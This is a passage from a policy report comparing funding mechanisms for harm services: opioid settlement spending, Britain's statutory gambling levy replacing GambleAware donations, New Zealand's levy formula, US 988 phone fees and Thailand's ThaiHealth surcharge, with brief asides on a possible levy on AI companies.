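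Only 13 states and Washington, D.C., restrict supplantation, the use of settlement money to replace existing funding, according to Shi and Wen (2026), in *The Effect of Opioid Abatement Funds on the Utilization of Medications*. Exhibit E does not explicitly prohibit it either, according to Reason Foundation's *Best practices to prevent misuse of opioid settlement funds*. Legislators have a reason to leave it legal, since inflation and federal funding cuts have strained their budgets. The freed money can also do some good. Scott County, Indiana, spent more than $250,000 of settlement money on the salaries of its health director and ambulance staff, according to ArcaMax's *Swap funds or add services?*. The county used the savings to buy an ambulance and build up a reserve for its health department.

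Connecticut requires a yearly check that spending on the opioid crisis at least matches the previous year's. This rule is more practical because comparing two budgets is much easier than establishing what a government would otherwise have spent. But the rule as described does not adjust for inflation. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a budget that stays the same for five years loses about 14 percent of its value.

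### Did the money save lives?

Overdose deaths have fallen substantially since the payments began. They fell by nearly 14 percent in 2025, the third annual drop in a row, according to CDC figures cited in a Wisconsin Watch opinion article (2026). The settlements probably explain little of the decline, because deaths were already falling in 2023, when governments had spent or committed only about a third of what they had received. Deaths have since fallen in almost every state, including places that had spent almost none of their settlement money.

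A nationwide decline in overdose deaths is more likely to have nationwide causes, such as a less deadly drug supply or wider access to naloxone. Settlement money paid for some of that naloxone, so it may well have prevented some deaths, but the national trend cannot show how many.

Comparing states is a better approach. In *The Relationship Between Receipt of Opioid Settlement Funds and Reductions*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) examined whether opioid deaths fell more in states that received more money per person. According to Shi and Wen, early research found that settlement money is associated with reductions in deaths. But the formula for dividing the national settlements gives more to states that opioids hit harder, and because those states had more deaths to begin with, their deaths could have fallen more even without the money.

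Suppose overdose deaths fell by 30 percent everywhere for reasons unrelated to the settlements. A state with 50 deaths per 100,000 people would have 15 fewer, while a state with 20 would have 6 fewer. If the first state also received more money per person, the payments would appear to have saved lives even if they had no effect. Researchers can adjust for how bad the crisis was in each state, but states also differ in their drug supply and health services.

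To estimate the effect on treatment, Shi and Wen compared states that put settlement money into treatment in 2022 and 2023 with states that did not, weighting the comparison states so that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Settlement spending on treatment raised admissions to addiction treatment by an estimated 13 percent. Chance alone would produce a result at least that large about 6 percent of the time. They detected no effect on the use of medications such as methadone and buprenorphine, the treatments with the strongest evidence.

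In states that prohibit using settlement money to replace existing funding, spending on treatment appeared to raise the rate of admissions involving medication by 233 percent, but there was no significant effect in states without a ban. This is what one would expect if bans forced governments to add services instead of spending the money on services they already funded.

The estimate is much too large to take at face value. The main analysis recorded only whether a state had put any settlement money into treatment, not how much. Connecticut, which has a ban, had committed just $228,000 and Colorado had committed $18.2 million, but the analysis treated them the same. Sums like Connecticut's are unlikely to have more than tripled the use of medication across a state. States with bans may also have already been more committed to treatment, and Shi and Wen caution that the result rests on few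 comparison states. Bans deserve further study, but this result is not yet good evidence that they work.

Better studies would need records of when the money reached each service. The database Shi and Wen used combines two years and does not separate commitments from spending, so a clinic that opened in 2022 looks the same as one that was still only planned at the end of 2023. With those dates, researchers could compare a county whose clinic opened early with a similar county still waiting for one. A fund that supported crisis lines would be easier to test because the 988 network already measures how many calls counsellors answer in each state. A state could see within months whether the money had helped more people get through.

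## Why did Britain replace gambling industry donations with a levy?

Britain brought in a levy because the old system let each gambling company decide how much to give, and because some patients, clinicians and campaigners did not trust services that depended on the industry's donations. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than twice what companies had given the main gambling charity in their most generous year. Companies also lost their say over who received the money. But the government chose the new recipients so late that some charities' old funding ran out before they knew whether they would get any more.

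### How the voluntary system worked

Gambling companies had to contribute to research, education or treatment each year to keep their licences. The Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, let each company decide how much to give. Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that paid other organisations to treat people, funded research and the National Gambling Helpline, and ran its own public campaigns.

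GambleAware asked companies for at least 0.1 percent of their gross gambling yield, the money they keep from stakes after paying winnings. In the first half of 2021/22, donations ranged from £7 to £4 million, according to UK Fundraising's *GambleAware received donations & pledges totalling £10.6m*. SBC News' *GambleAware unveils first RET contributions ahead of statutory levy change* (2024) reports that one company gave £7 and another £10 in the spring of 2024. A £7 gift would meet the guideline only if the company had kept no more than £7,000 from its customers. These companies may have given more later, since most donations came near the end of the financial year.

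The voluntary system grew because the four largest operators chose to give more. In 2020 they promised to raise their contributions from 0.25 percent of yield to 1 percent by 2023/24. In 2023/24 they provided £46.6 million of the £49.5 million in voluntary donations that GambleAware received.

| Year | Voluntary donations to GambleAware |
|---|---|
| 2019/20 | £10.05 million |
| 2022/23 | £43.5 million from the four largest operators alone |
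| 2023/24 | £49.5 million |
| 2024/25 | just over £24 million |

The 2019/20 total was the first to reach the charity's £10 million target, according to SBC News' *GambleAware donations top £10m for 2019/20* (2020). Public Gaming's figure for 2024/25 is about half the previous year's. The four companies' pledge had run out, and they knew they would soon have to pay anyway because the government had begun consulting on a levy in October 2023.

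GambleAware drew on its reserves instead of cutting its services to match its income. Its *Annual Report and Financial Statements* for 2024/25 show that it spent £49.1 million and received £29.7 million. The reserves included what remained of £33.5 million that the Gambling Commission had allocated to it from regulatory settlements, which companies pay when the regulator finds failings. GambleAware also ran a stabilisation fund for organisations that had lost income because of the planned levy, and supported 12 of them from April 2025.

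A charity without such reserves would have had to close services. Companies owed their first levy payments in October 2025, and the first prevention grants did not start until April 2026, two and a half years after the consultation opened. A legislature that announced a levy on AI companies long before collecting it could cause a similar funding gap if those companies were already donating to crisis lines.

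### Did donors influence GambleAware?

Claire Murdoch, then the national mental health director of NHS England, stopped taking GambleAware's money for NHS gambling clinics in April 2022. She wrote in her letter to the charity, *Ceasing of the dual commissioning and funding by Gamble Aware* (Murdoch, 2022), that patients had expressed concern about using services paid for by the industry and that clinicians saw a conflict of interest. She also thanked GambleAware for helping the NHS open clinics faster than it otherwise could have.

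The NHS could afford to refuse the gambling industry's money. Its clinics had received £1.2 million of the £16 million that the industry gave GambleAware between April and December 2021, according to BBC News' *NHS stops taking gambling funds to treat addiction*. The NHS itself spent £3 million on the clinics in 2021/22, according to a minister's answer to Parliament in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*. The charities in GambleAware's treatment network had no NHS budget to replace the industry's money, and they kept taking it.

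Murdoch objected to the route the money took, not to charging the industry. In the same letter, she asked GambleAware to keep calling for heavier gambling taxes to raise public funds to address gambling harm. Companies would have to pay such a tax and would get no credit for doing so.

In March 2024 the Good Law Project, a group that brings public interest lawsuits, helped Annie Ashton and Will Prochaska make a broader complaint about GambleAware to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities. Ashton's husband, Luke, had taken his own life because of gambling, and Prochaska campaigns for gambling reform. According to Good Law Project's *Charity Commission opens investigation into GambleAware* (2024), they argued that GambleAware had adopted the industry's view of the problem, teaching people to gamble responsibly when it should have warned them about products designed to addict them.

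The Charity Commission closed its case on GambleAware in July 2024. It was satisfied that the trustees had taken appropriate steps to keep the charity independent, and it gave them some advice (Civil Society, *Charity regulator assured of GambleAware's independence and closes case*, 2024). GambleAware (2024) stressed that the regulator had made no findings against it. Its trustees came from the NHS, public health and other charities, and it had long maintained that donors had no say in its work.

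This outcome is good evidence against direct interference, such as a bookmaker vetoing a research grant. It is weaker evidence against Ashton and Prochaska's complaint, because a charity with sound procedures can still avoid, unprompted, subjects that would upset its donors. The Good Law Project's Hannah Greer said that 60 percent of the industry's profits came from the 5 percent of customers who were problem gamblers or at risk. If so, a company would lose far more from a campaign against its most addictive products than from one encouraging customers to show restraint.

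GambleAware did sometimes take positions the industry was unlikely to welcome. In May 2024 it recommended replacing "Take Time To Think", the slogan on gambling advertisements, with health warnings based on research with more than 7,000 participants. But the government had already promised a levy by then, so GambleAware had less to lose by annoying its donors than it would have had five years earlier. Some people closer to the industry thought it had become too hostile to gambling. SBC News (2026) reports that Steve Hoare, who edits the Player Protection Hub, accused it of adopting the "prohibitionist rhetoric" of anti-gambling campaigners.

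Nobody has shown that donors changed what GambleAware did, but the voluntary system had a second weakness because it could deter patients. If someone with a gambling addiction avoids a clinic because a bookmaker helps to pay for it, they go without treatment, however independent the clinic is. Murdoch did not report how many patients felt this way, so it is hard to tell how many the old funding kept away.

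### Why GambleAware wanted a levy

GambleAware had itself been calling for a levy since 2017. It wanted predictable income, because a treatment service that signs a three-year lease cannot easily depend on a sum that donors choose each year. It also hoped to keep control of how the money was spent, so it had an interest in the outcome.

In its reply to the government's consultation, GambleAware asked for a single body to commission both prevention and treatment, working from a national strategy. It warned that splitting the two could make services harder to coordinate, and said charities urgently needed to know how they would be funded during the change. The government split the work between public bodies and gave GambleAware no role.

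Researchers also wanted a levy. *Gambling Disorder in the United Kingdom* proposed one of 1 percent, with an independent body such as the Medical Research Council distributing the research money. It argued that no organisation dependent on the industry for its existence should hold or administer the funds, which would have ruled out GambleAware.

### What companies now pay

The levy began on 6 April 2025 under the Gambling Levy Regulations, according to the Gambling Commission's *Statutory Gambling Levy*. The Commission collects it, and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) sets the rates. By 1 October each year, companies pay a percentage of their previous year's yield. The rate depends on the type of gambling, as it does in New Zealand's older levy.

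| Type of gambling | Rate | Bill on £10 million of yield |
|---|---|---|
| Most online gambling, and gambling software | 1.1% | £110,000 |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% | £50,000 |
| Bookmakers at racecourses, bingo halls, adult gaming centres | 0.2% | £20,000 |
| Family entertainment centres, pool betting, makers and suppliers of machines | 0.1% | £10,000 |

Charity and council lotteries pay 0.1 percent of what they keep after prizes and good causes. The National Lottery is exempt, and the government does not expect payment from anyone who owes less than £10, according to its guidance, *Statutory gambling levy*. A licensed company that owes £10 or more can no longer meet its obligation with a £7 donation.

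The levy costs the industry little compared with its income. Dawson (2026) reports in *Britain's gambling market grows to £17.46 billion in FY2026* that the British market's yield was £17.46 billion in the 2026 financial year. The first year's levy was equivalent to about 0.7 percent of that, or 70p for every £100 customers lost.

Most of the extra money seems to have come from companies outside the big four. The four gave £46.6 million in 2023/24. If that was 1 percent of their yield, as they had promised, they would owe about £51 million even at the levy's top rate of 1.1 percent. Other companies would then have paid nearly £70 million of the first year's levy, compared with the £2.9 million they gave GambleAware in 2023/24. The comparison is rough, because the four companies' yield has changed since then and some companies also gave to other charities. In a statement published by PoliticsHome,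 the Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, put donations from companies outside the largest operators at around £10 million a year. Even compared with that figure, the smaller companies' contribution rose about sevenfold.

Under the voluntary system, a company that gave generously paid for services that its rivals' customers also used, while the rivals kept their money. This is a strong argument for a compulsory levy, regardless of whether GambleAware was independent. If one AI developer gave heavily to crisis lines, the others would likewise be tempted to give little.

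### Who spends the money

By law, the levy pays only for research, prevention and treatment. The table splits the first year's £120 million according to the government's percentages and compares the amounts with what GambleAware spent in 2024/25.

| Purpose | Share | Levy, first year | GambleAware, 2024/25 | Who commissions the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 50% | £60 million | £37.7 million | NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
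| Prevention | 30% | £36 million | £7.4 million | Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID) and the Scottish and Welsh governments |
| Research | 20% | £24 million | £3.8 million | UK Research and Innovation, with a small part for the Gambling Commission |

OHID is part of the health department, and UK Research and Innovation is the government's main research funder. Research gains the most, with more than six times what GambleAware spent on it. GambleAware had wanted at least as much for prevention as for treatment, arguing that it costs less to prevent a gambling problem than to treat one.

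The increase for treatment may be smaller than it looks. NHS England is now responsible for the whole treatment pathway, from referral to aftercare, and the NHS provides some of it. After 2022 the NHS paid for its gambling clinics from its general budget. If NHS England now pays for them from the levy, that money will replace existing funding instead of adding to it, as with the treatment centres in Washington, D.C. The levy's ringfence cannot prevent this, because the clinics provide gambling treatment.

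### The handover in 2026

GambleAware's trustees decided in July 2025 to close the charity by March 2026, which gave the government about eight months to replace it. In December, Murray (2025) told Parliament that charities would be able to apply for prevention money in the new year, and that the government would soon confirm its plans for treatment charities. OHID took applications between 14 January and 6 February 2026.

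Applicants for the new grants learned the result 13 days before the funding was due to begin, according to Focus Gaming News' *Concerns raised over UK gambling levy rollout*. The Gambling Lived Experience Network, which represents people harmed by gambling, called the competition for grants "needlessly reckless". It pointed out that many small charities had no other income and would probably not reopen if they closed. A charity that expected to lose its funding on 31 March had to warn its staff before it knew the result.

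OHID provisionally awarded £25.4 million over two years to 33 organisations, according to its *VCSE sector gambling harms prevention and resilience funding* (2026). Treatment funding was further behind. NHS England took over treatment on 1 April, but some time later its *Gambling Harms Treatment Programme* still described the year's awards as due "in the coming weeks".

DCMS set up a transition fund in the last days of March to address the risk of a gap in funding. Civil Society's *Short-term fund 'rapidly' set up after gambling levy raises £120m* (2026) reports that the department blamed this risk on tight timetables. The fund covered April to June and paid each charity at most a quarter of its annual funding under the old system.

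Under the rules in DCMS's *Gambling Levy Transition Fund* (2026), a charity that won a small levy grant could end up with less money than if it had won nothing, because only charities that had failed to win any levy grant could apply. Suppose a charity had received £240,000 a year from GambleAware. If OHID and NHS England both refused it a grant, it could claim up to £60,000 for the three months the fund covered. If OHID awarded it £20,000 a year, it would receive £5,000 for those months and could not claim transition money, leaving it up to £55,000 worse off.

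The money also normally came in arrears, at the end of June. A charity could ask for it earlier if it could show that it lacked reserves, but could not spend the money on redundancy payments. The DCMS fund was supposed to cover for NHS England's, but a charity first had to prove that NHS England had rejected it. Any charity still waiting for NHS England's decision could therefore get no more than a conditional promise from DCMS.

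The clearest loss was TalkBanStop, a free scheme that since 2020 had combined support from GamCare, which runs the national helpline, with two ways of blocking access to gambling. One was Gamban's software, which blocks gambling sites and apps. Gamban announced the scheme's closure on the day GambleAware shut. Gamban said OHID had refused to fund it because it was a limited company, and it began charging users in England and Scotland, though not in Wales. People could still call GamCare and get free blocking software from BetBlocker, a charity OHID had funded, but someone in the middle of a relapse now had to find these services separately.

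OHID later changed course. On 6 November it added seven organisations to the prevention fund (Tupikova, 2026, *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*). Gamban's provisional award was £2.71 million, and the fund grew to £39.7 million for 40 organisations (Evans, 2026, *OHID expands gambling-harm funding to £39.7 million across 40 organisations*). If OHID thought Gamban's software worth that much, keeping it free in April was probably worthwhile too.

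Wales took even longer to fund its charities. *£1.4m fund to support gambling harm prevention across Wales* (Betteley, 2026) describes a two-year, £1.4 million fund for them that opened in July 2026, almost four months after GambleAware closed.

Large charities were in a better position to wait. GamCare's reserves had risen to £16 million by the time it moved to levy funding, according to *GamCare Reserves Hit £16m Ahead Of Levy Shift* (2026), and it won the largest prevention grant, of just over £4 million. GamCare also owns the helpline's number, which gambling companies, banks and councils already use in their advertising and referrals, according to an NHS England procurement notice. Changing the number would have meant persuading all of them to update it, so NHS England treated continuity as critical.

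Small charities had neither large reserves nor a well-known phone number. Beyond TalkBanStop, most of the public evidence of damage is warnings from people in the field, and nobody appears to have counted the services that closed or the people who lost help. Jordan Lea, who founded the charity Deal Me Out, feared a "brain drain" as experienced staff left. This loss would be hard to see in spending figures, because a new provider can have the same budget as the old one but much less experience.

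### How independent is the new system?

Gambling companies no longer decide how much to pay or who receives it. OHID's grants also require charities to stop taking direct industry funding after 1 April 2026, except from the National Lottery and charity lotteries. A charity therefore cannot take levy money for its helpline while taking a bookmaker's money for its school lessons. Councils, which share another £12 million for prevention, must meet a similar condition, according to *Preventing gambling harms* (2026).

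OHID also made applicants review any materials they had produced with money from the industry or GambleAware. Publishing what the charities changed, and why, would help the public judge whether the critics had been right. If the charities rewrote many lessons on addictive products, that would suggest the old funding had shaped what children heard. Few changes would make GambleAware's defence look stronger, although charities may be slow to find fault with their own work.

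The ban makes charities more dependent on the government. Under the old system, a charity that lost GambleAware's support could at least ask a company for help. Now it has to satisfy OHID or NHS England, or raise money from the public for an unpopular cause. The transition fund also barred charities from spending its money on lobbying. This rule is common for public grants, but it matters more when the government is almost the only funder.

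Some critics expect the levy to introduce new biases. Dan Waugh of Regulus Partners, a consultancy that works with the gambling industry, told SBC News that ideology might now shape research priorities. He also noted that the levy would raise less if policy drove people away from licensed gambling. American states came to depend on cigarette sales in the same way. In Britain the levy probably adds little to the government's dependence on gambling revenue, because the government already taxes gambling much more heavily. Since April 2026, an online casino has paid £40 in duty on every £100 it keeps from customers, and only £1.10 in levy.

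The charities are more exposed than the Treasury to a fall in the industry's yield. If yield fell by 10 percent in every part of the industry, the levy would raise about £12 million less, but people who had become addicted in earlier years would still need treatment.

### Has treatment improved?

It is too early to know whether the levy works better than donations did. The new bodies have been in charge only since April 2026, and more money for treatment does not guarantee that more people recover. DCMS has promised to report every year on the levy's finances and progress. Those reports would be most useful if they used measures that existed before the change.

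Half the people referred to GambleAware's treatment network were seen within five days, and the helpline took about 52,000 calls and online chats a year. NHS England could report both figures on the same basis to allow comparison. GambleAware also reported that nine in ten patients improved after completing treatment, but this figure excludes everyone who dropped out, so a service could raise it by losing its most difficult patients early.

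The most important figure may be GambleAware's estimate that about 90 percent of people experiencing gambling harm do not seek formal support. If distrust of industry money kept many of them away, more should seek help now that the NHS runs the system. The change of funder will make little difference if they stayed away out of shame or because they did not think they had a problem.

Researchers will find it hard to separate the levy's effects from those of other changes made at the same time. Every part of Britain changed systems in the same year, so no region kept the old one for comparison, and the rise in online gambling duty began the day after GambleAware closed. Differences in timing could help a little. For instance, England made its first prevention grants to charities in the spring, while Wales only invited applications in the summer. NHS England also expects regional NHS bodies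 called integrated care boards to commission treatment provided after April 2027, so treatment charities could face a second change of funder only a year after the first.

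## How have other levies divided the bill and protected the money?

New Zealand splits the cost of its gambling-harm services among gambling companies using a formula based on how much their customers lose and how many of them seek help. Thirteen American states fund the 988 crisis line partly through a fee on phone lines, and Thailand funds health promotion through a surcharge on alcohol and tobacco taxes. All three schemes raise money more dependably than donations do, but there is no clear evidence of how much good the money did.

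### New Zealand's formula

Britain fixes the rates of its gambling levy and spends whatever they raise. New Zealand, which has had a levy since 2004, decides what its services will cost over three years and then sets rates to recover that amount. Four sectors pay: casinos, gaming machines in pubs and clubs, the betting agency TAB NZ, and the national lottery, Lotto NZ.

Section 320 of the Gambling Act 2003, reproduced in the Gambling Commission's *Relevant Sections of Gambling Act 2003*, gives the formula for each sector's rate:

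*levy rate = ({[(A × W1) + (B × W2)] × C} ± R) ÷ D*

- A is the sector's share of what gamblers currently lose in all the sectors that pay.
- B is the sector's share of the people who seek help from gambling services.
- W1 and W2 are the weights on A and B, and they add up to 1.
- C is the cost of the services for the period, including prevention and research.
- R is what the sector underpaid in earlier periods, which the formula adds, or overpaid, which it subtracts.
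- D is the forecast of gamblers' losses in the sector during the period.

Everything before the division sign gives the sector's bill in dollars. Dividing by D turns the bill into a percentage of losses.

Suppose a country has only gaming machines and a lottery, and its services will cost $30 million over three years. Machines account for 40 percent of gamblers' losses and 80 percent of the people seeking help. If losses have a weight of 0.3 and help-seeking has a weight of 0.7, the machines' share of the cost is (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.8 × 0.7) = 0.68, or $20.4 million. Machine operators underpaid by $0.6 million last time, so they owe $21 million. If gamblers are likely to lose $1.2 billion on machines over the three years, the levy rate is 1.75 percent of those losses.

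The lottery's share is (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.7) = 0.32, or $9.6 million. It overpaid by $0.6 million last time, so it owes $9 million. Its rate is 0.5 percent of the $1.8 billion in forecast losses.

| Weight on losses / help-seeking | Machines' bill | Machines' rate | Lottery's bill | Lottery's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 95 | $24.0 million | 2.00% | $6.0 million | 0.33% |
| 30 / 70 | $21.0 million | 1.75% | $9.0 million | 0.50% |
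| 50 / 50 | $18.6 million | 1.55% | $11.4 million | 0.63% |

The total is $30 million under any weighting, so changing the weights saves some sectors money at the expense of others. In New Zealand, machine operators asked for a 50/50 weighting, while Lotto NZ, TAB NZ and the casinos wanted more weight on help-seeking. The Ministry of Health and Department of Internal Affairs' *Stage 2 Cost Recovery Impact Statement Problem Gambling Levy 2025/26 to 2027/28* acknowledges that each sector supported the option that would cost it least and that no weighting is scientifically correct.

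The government kept the 30/70 weighting, which replaced 10/90 in 2019. Its main argument for giving losses some weight is that nearly half of all gambling harm falls on low-risk gamblers. People who seek treatment tend to have severe problems, so counting only them would miss much of the harm.

The current rates took effect in July 2025, according to Inland Revenue's *Problem gambling levy* (2025). The shares and expected bills come from the Ministry of Health's *Strategy to Prevent and Minimise Gambling Harm 2025/26 to 2027/28* (2025).

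| Sector | Share of losses | Share of people seeking help | Levy rate | Expected bill over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in pubs and clubs | 37.1% | 54.3% | 1.24% | NZ$41.3 million |
| Casinos | 21.2% | 20.4% | 0.89% | NZ$17.5 million |
| Lotto NZ | 28.4% | 15.0% | 0.69% | NZ$16.0 million |
| TAB NZ | 13.3% | 10.2% | 0.74% | NZ$8.9 million |

The services have a budget of NZ$81.4 million for the three years. That is about NZ$27 million a year, or 1 percent of what gamblers lose.

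### A charge on seeking help

Part of this formula has the same fault as a charge per referral, because a sector pays more when more of its customers get help. The impact statement warns that too much weight on help-seeking could discourage operators from looking out for problem gamblers and encouraging them to seek treatment.

The size of this incentive depends on how many companies share the bill. With the current weights and budget, one more machine gambler seeking help in 2023, the year the formula used, would have raised the machine sector's three-year bill by about NZ$6,700. That is about NZ$7 for each of the sector's 977 venues, which would hardly influence a pub landlord. Lotto NZ is the only company in its sector, so one more lottery player seeking help would have cost it the full increase of about NZ$12,400. An AI levy built this way would have a few very large payers, each closer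 to Lotto NZ's position than to the landlord's.

The formula also charges only the companies the law covers, so foreign online casinos have paid nothing, although some of their customers use the services. New Zealand now plans to license up to 15 of them, starting in early 2027, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Online Casino Gambling*. Those licensed will pay a levy of 1.24 percent, the same rate as pub machines, according to HGM Legal's *New Zealand’s online gambling laws get a shake up*.

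### Steady money, few patients

The levy gives New Zealand's services a steadier income than a fixed percentage would. In 2021/22, gamblers' losses fell by 14 percent and casino losses by 31 percent, according to the Gambling Commission's *Report on the Proposed Problem Gambling Levy* (2025). Under a fixed-percentage levy like Britain's, the money for services would have fallen too. New Zealand's government pays for the services from its health budget and uses the levy to reimburse itself. If a sector pays too little in one period, the formula adds the shortfall to its next bill.

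But New Zealand's services reach few of the people who need them. They treated 6,516 gamblers in 2022/23, while a survey the following year found about 104,000 adults at moderate or high risk of harm from their gambling. Even if everyone treated came from that group, the services reached only one in sixteen. The national helpline was used by 2,706 people, which would raise the share to about 9 percent if none of them also had treatment. GambleAware similarly estimates that about 90 percent of people with gambling problems in Britain do not seek formal support. New Zealand has had a compulsory levy for two decades, so replacing donations with a levy may not by itself bring many more people into treatment.

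The number of people seeking help has also fallen. The formula's count fell 40 percent, from 6,525 in 2013/14 to 3,897 in 2023. This count leaves out brief interventions and people whose main problem is with a form of gambling that pays no levy. A fall in harm probably does not explain the drop, because surveys found that the share of people with gambling problems barely changed between 2014 and 2020. More people may be getting help elsewhere, or the services may have become harder to reach or less appealing.

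New Zealand's Gambling Commission, an independent body that advises ministers on the levy, concluded that the health ministry had spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" without evidence of a substantial effect on harm. The ministry replied that evaluations had found individual services effective, and that harm had stayed level even though people were losing more money gambling. Both could be right, because a counselling service can help its clients without reaching enough people to change the national figures.

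Before each new levy period, the ministry must assess what services people need, publish a costed plan and consult the public. The Commission then holds a meeting for the companies that pay the levy and the services that receive the money. At the 2025 meeting, the machine operators' association argued against any increase beyond inflation, pointing out that every extra dollar of levy would come out of its members' grants to community groups. The association had an interest in a smaller bill, but it also asked what the spending had achieved. Synergia, the Commission's own expert adviser, had been asking that since 2019.

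The ministry wanted NZ$91.8 million for the new period, but the Commission recommended keeping the budget at NZ$76.1 million. Ministers settled on NZ$81.4 million and took the whole increase from money left unspent in the previous period. The budget rose 7 percent after consumer prices had risen by about 14 percent in three years, so services lost some funding in real terms, partly because the ministry had failed to evaluate its strategy.

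### A few cents on every phone line

A 2020 federal law lets states charge phone customers a fee to fund 988. Ten states had agreed to do so by July 2024, according to Route Fifty (2024), and thirteen by late 2025, according to the *988 Fee FAQs* (2025) from NASMHPD, the association of state mental health directors. They include California, Colorado, Delaware, Maryland, Minnesota, Nevada, Oregon, Virginia and Washington.

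The fees ranged from 7 to 72 cents a month in 2025, according to Vibrant's *2025 988 state funding and appropriations report* (2026), though the Washington Times gave the lowest as 12 cents. California charges 5 cents a month in 2026. A Californian with one phone therefore pays 60 cents a year, less than the high estimate of 95 cents per ChatGPT user for the cost of chatbot referrals.

| State | Monthly fee | Revenue |
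|---|---|---|
| California | 5 cents (2026) | $28.5 million a year, projected |
| Minnesota | 12 cents (2024) | $9.8 million a year, estimated before the fee began |
| Washington | 24 cents from 2021, 40 cents from 2023 | $11 million reported by mid-2024 |

A small phone fee can raise a lot because nearly everyone has a phone. California has about 47.5 million lines, so Delaware's fee of 60 cents per line a month would raise about $342 million a year there. When these fees raise little, it is mostly because legislatures have chosen to set them low.

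California calculates its fee much as New Zealand sets its levy. *9 8 8 Rate Calculation Surcharge Methodology Calendar Year 2026*, from the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), starts with $62.8 million of planned spending and subtracts $45.2 million left over from the year before, leaving $17.6 million in new money needed. About 3 cents a month would have covered this, so a 5-cent fee should leave nearly $11 million in the fund. If planned spending stayed the same the next year, the state would have to raise the fee to about 9 cents.

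The $45.2 million left over was more than the extra $37 million that Gail Pellerin sought for California's understaffed crisis centres. California planned to use the leftover money in 2025/26, but phone customers had paid it before the centres benefited.

NASMHPD's *988 fee faq october 2025* (2025) argues that fees are more reliable than appropriations, grants or donations. The association's members run the agencies that receive the money, but the claim is plausible because the number of phone lines changes little from year to year, and a fee usually continues until lawmakers repeal it, while an appropriation ends unless they renew it.

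A fixed fee does not grow with demand. Contacts to 988 rose by 15 percent in the year to March 2026. A state whose fee exactly covered its costs at the start of that year could pay for only about 87 percent of its contacts by the end, even if the cost per contact had not changed.

The same NASMHPD document lists as another benefit that the fees can relieve pressure on a state's general fund and free that money for other programmes. This is supplantation, though the fees might make the crisis line's income more secure.

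It is hard to tell whether the fees have improved the service. In May 2026, 26 states answered at least 90 percent of their 988 calls within the state, according to KFF. If only thirteen states had fees, at least half of those 26 reached that rate without one. A better test would compare answer rates before and after a state introduced its fee, and check whether the state kept up its other spending.

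The fees also leave out many crisis lines. KFF reports that only about 200 of America's 573 hotline centres belonged to the 988 network in 2024. If a chatbot refers someone to a centre outside the network, that centre would normally receive no money from the fees.

### What states did with 911 fees

Phone customers have long paid similar fees for 911, the American emergency number, and some states have spent the money on other things. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, has reported to Congress on this every year since 2009. It found that states and territories diverted about $285 million in 2017, nearly a tenth of the 911 fees they collected. New York and New Jersey accounted for most of the diverted money.

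New York put much of its 911 fee into the state's general budget. New Jersey spent most of its fee on other public safety work, including the state police. Nevada allowed counties to spend theirs on police body cameras. Much of this was legal under state law, because federal law had let each state define what its fee was for. In 2020, Congress told the FCC to define acceptable uses instead.

About nine in ten dollars raised by 911 fees stayed with the emergency service, a far better record than the tobacco settlement's. But the FCC relies on states' own reports and counts only fees spent on other purposes, so its figures would miss any cases where states used the fees to replace existing 911 funding.

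The rules for 988 fees were stricter from the start. States must keep the revenue in a designated account and spend it only on 988 services, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. The FCC also reports on these fees. A state would find it harder to spend this money on body cameras, but the rules do not require it to maintain its own spending on 988.

### Thailand's fund outside the budget

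Thailand went further in protecting its money from yearly budget decisions. A 2001 law created the Thai Health Promotion Foundation, known as ThaiHealth, and funded it with a 2 percent surcharge that companies pay on top of their alcohol and tobacco taxes. A cigarette maker that owes 50 baht in tax on a pack pays 51 baht, and the extra baht goes to ThaiHealth.

The levy brings in roughly 4 billion baht a year, or more than $100 million. ThaiHealth spends it on campaigns, research and grants to community groups, many of which work on smoking, drinking and road safety. Parliament does not have to approve the amount each year, so a health minister cannot quietly move the money to hospitals that run short.

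Higher taxes can make up for the income ThaiHealth loses when people smoke and drink less, so its funding doesn't necessarily give it a reason to go easy on either. If the government raised the tax on each pack by 20 percent and sales fell by 10 percent, ThaiHealth's income from cigarettes would rise by 8 percent. It can therefore support higher cigarette taxes without losing money, as long as the tax increase outweighs the drop in sales.

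The share of Thai adults who smoked fell from about a quarter in 2001 to about 17 percent in 2021. ThaiHealth probably contributed, but Thailand also raised tobacco taxes, restricted advertising and banned smoking in many public places. *The role of tobacco control policies in reducing smoking and deaths in a middle income nation* (David Levy and colleagues, 2008) used a simulation to separate the effects of such policies. It estimated that smoking in 2006 was 25 percent lower than it would have been without the policies Thailand had adopted since 1991. Tax rises and advertising bans had the largest effects.

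Thailand adopted many of those policies before ThaiHealth existed, so the foundation cannot take credit for the whole reduction. It may deserve some credit for later laws, since it funded groups that campaigned for them. Researchers cannot make the usual comparison between places with and without a programme, because ThaiHealth covers the whole country.

The foundation's independence depended on the government of the day. In 2015, under military rule, officials investigated its spending. They questioned whether some projects had much to do with health, and whether board members had links to organisations that received grants. The second concern was reasonable, because people who know enough about public health to run such a fund often work for groups that want its money. In January 2016 the prime minister, Prayut Chan-o-cha, used emergency powers to remove seven board members. Payments to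 many projects stalled during the dispute, and the government later considered capping the foundation's income.

ThaiHealth's surcharge kept coming in throughout, but many of the groups it funded could not get their money. The law had protected the foundation's income better than its funding decisions. A hostile government would have less to object to if a fund had clear limits on what it can support and barred board members from taking part in decisions about their own organisations.

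### Which protections worked

| | New Zealand levy | 988 phone fees | ThaiHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictability** | High within each three-year period | High, but a fixed fee does not rise with demand | Fairly high, though income depends on taxed sales |
| **Diversion** | Law limits spending to gambling harm | Law limits spending to 988, but states can cut their own funding | Outside the yearly budget, but the government can intervene |
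| **Accountability** | Open hearings and an independent adviser | State reports to the FCC | Audits and reports to government, with disputes over conflicts of interest |
| **Demonstrated benefit** | Some services evaluated, no proven effect on national harm | More money, unknown effect on answer rates | Smoking fell, but the foundation's share is uncertain |

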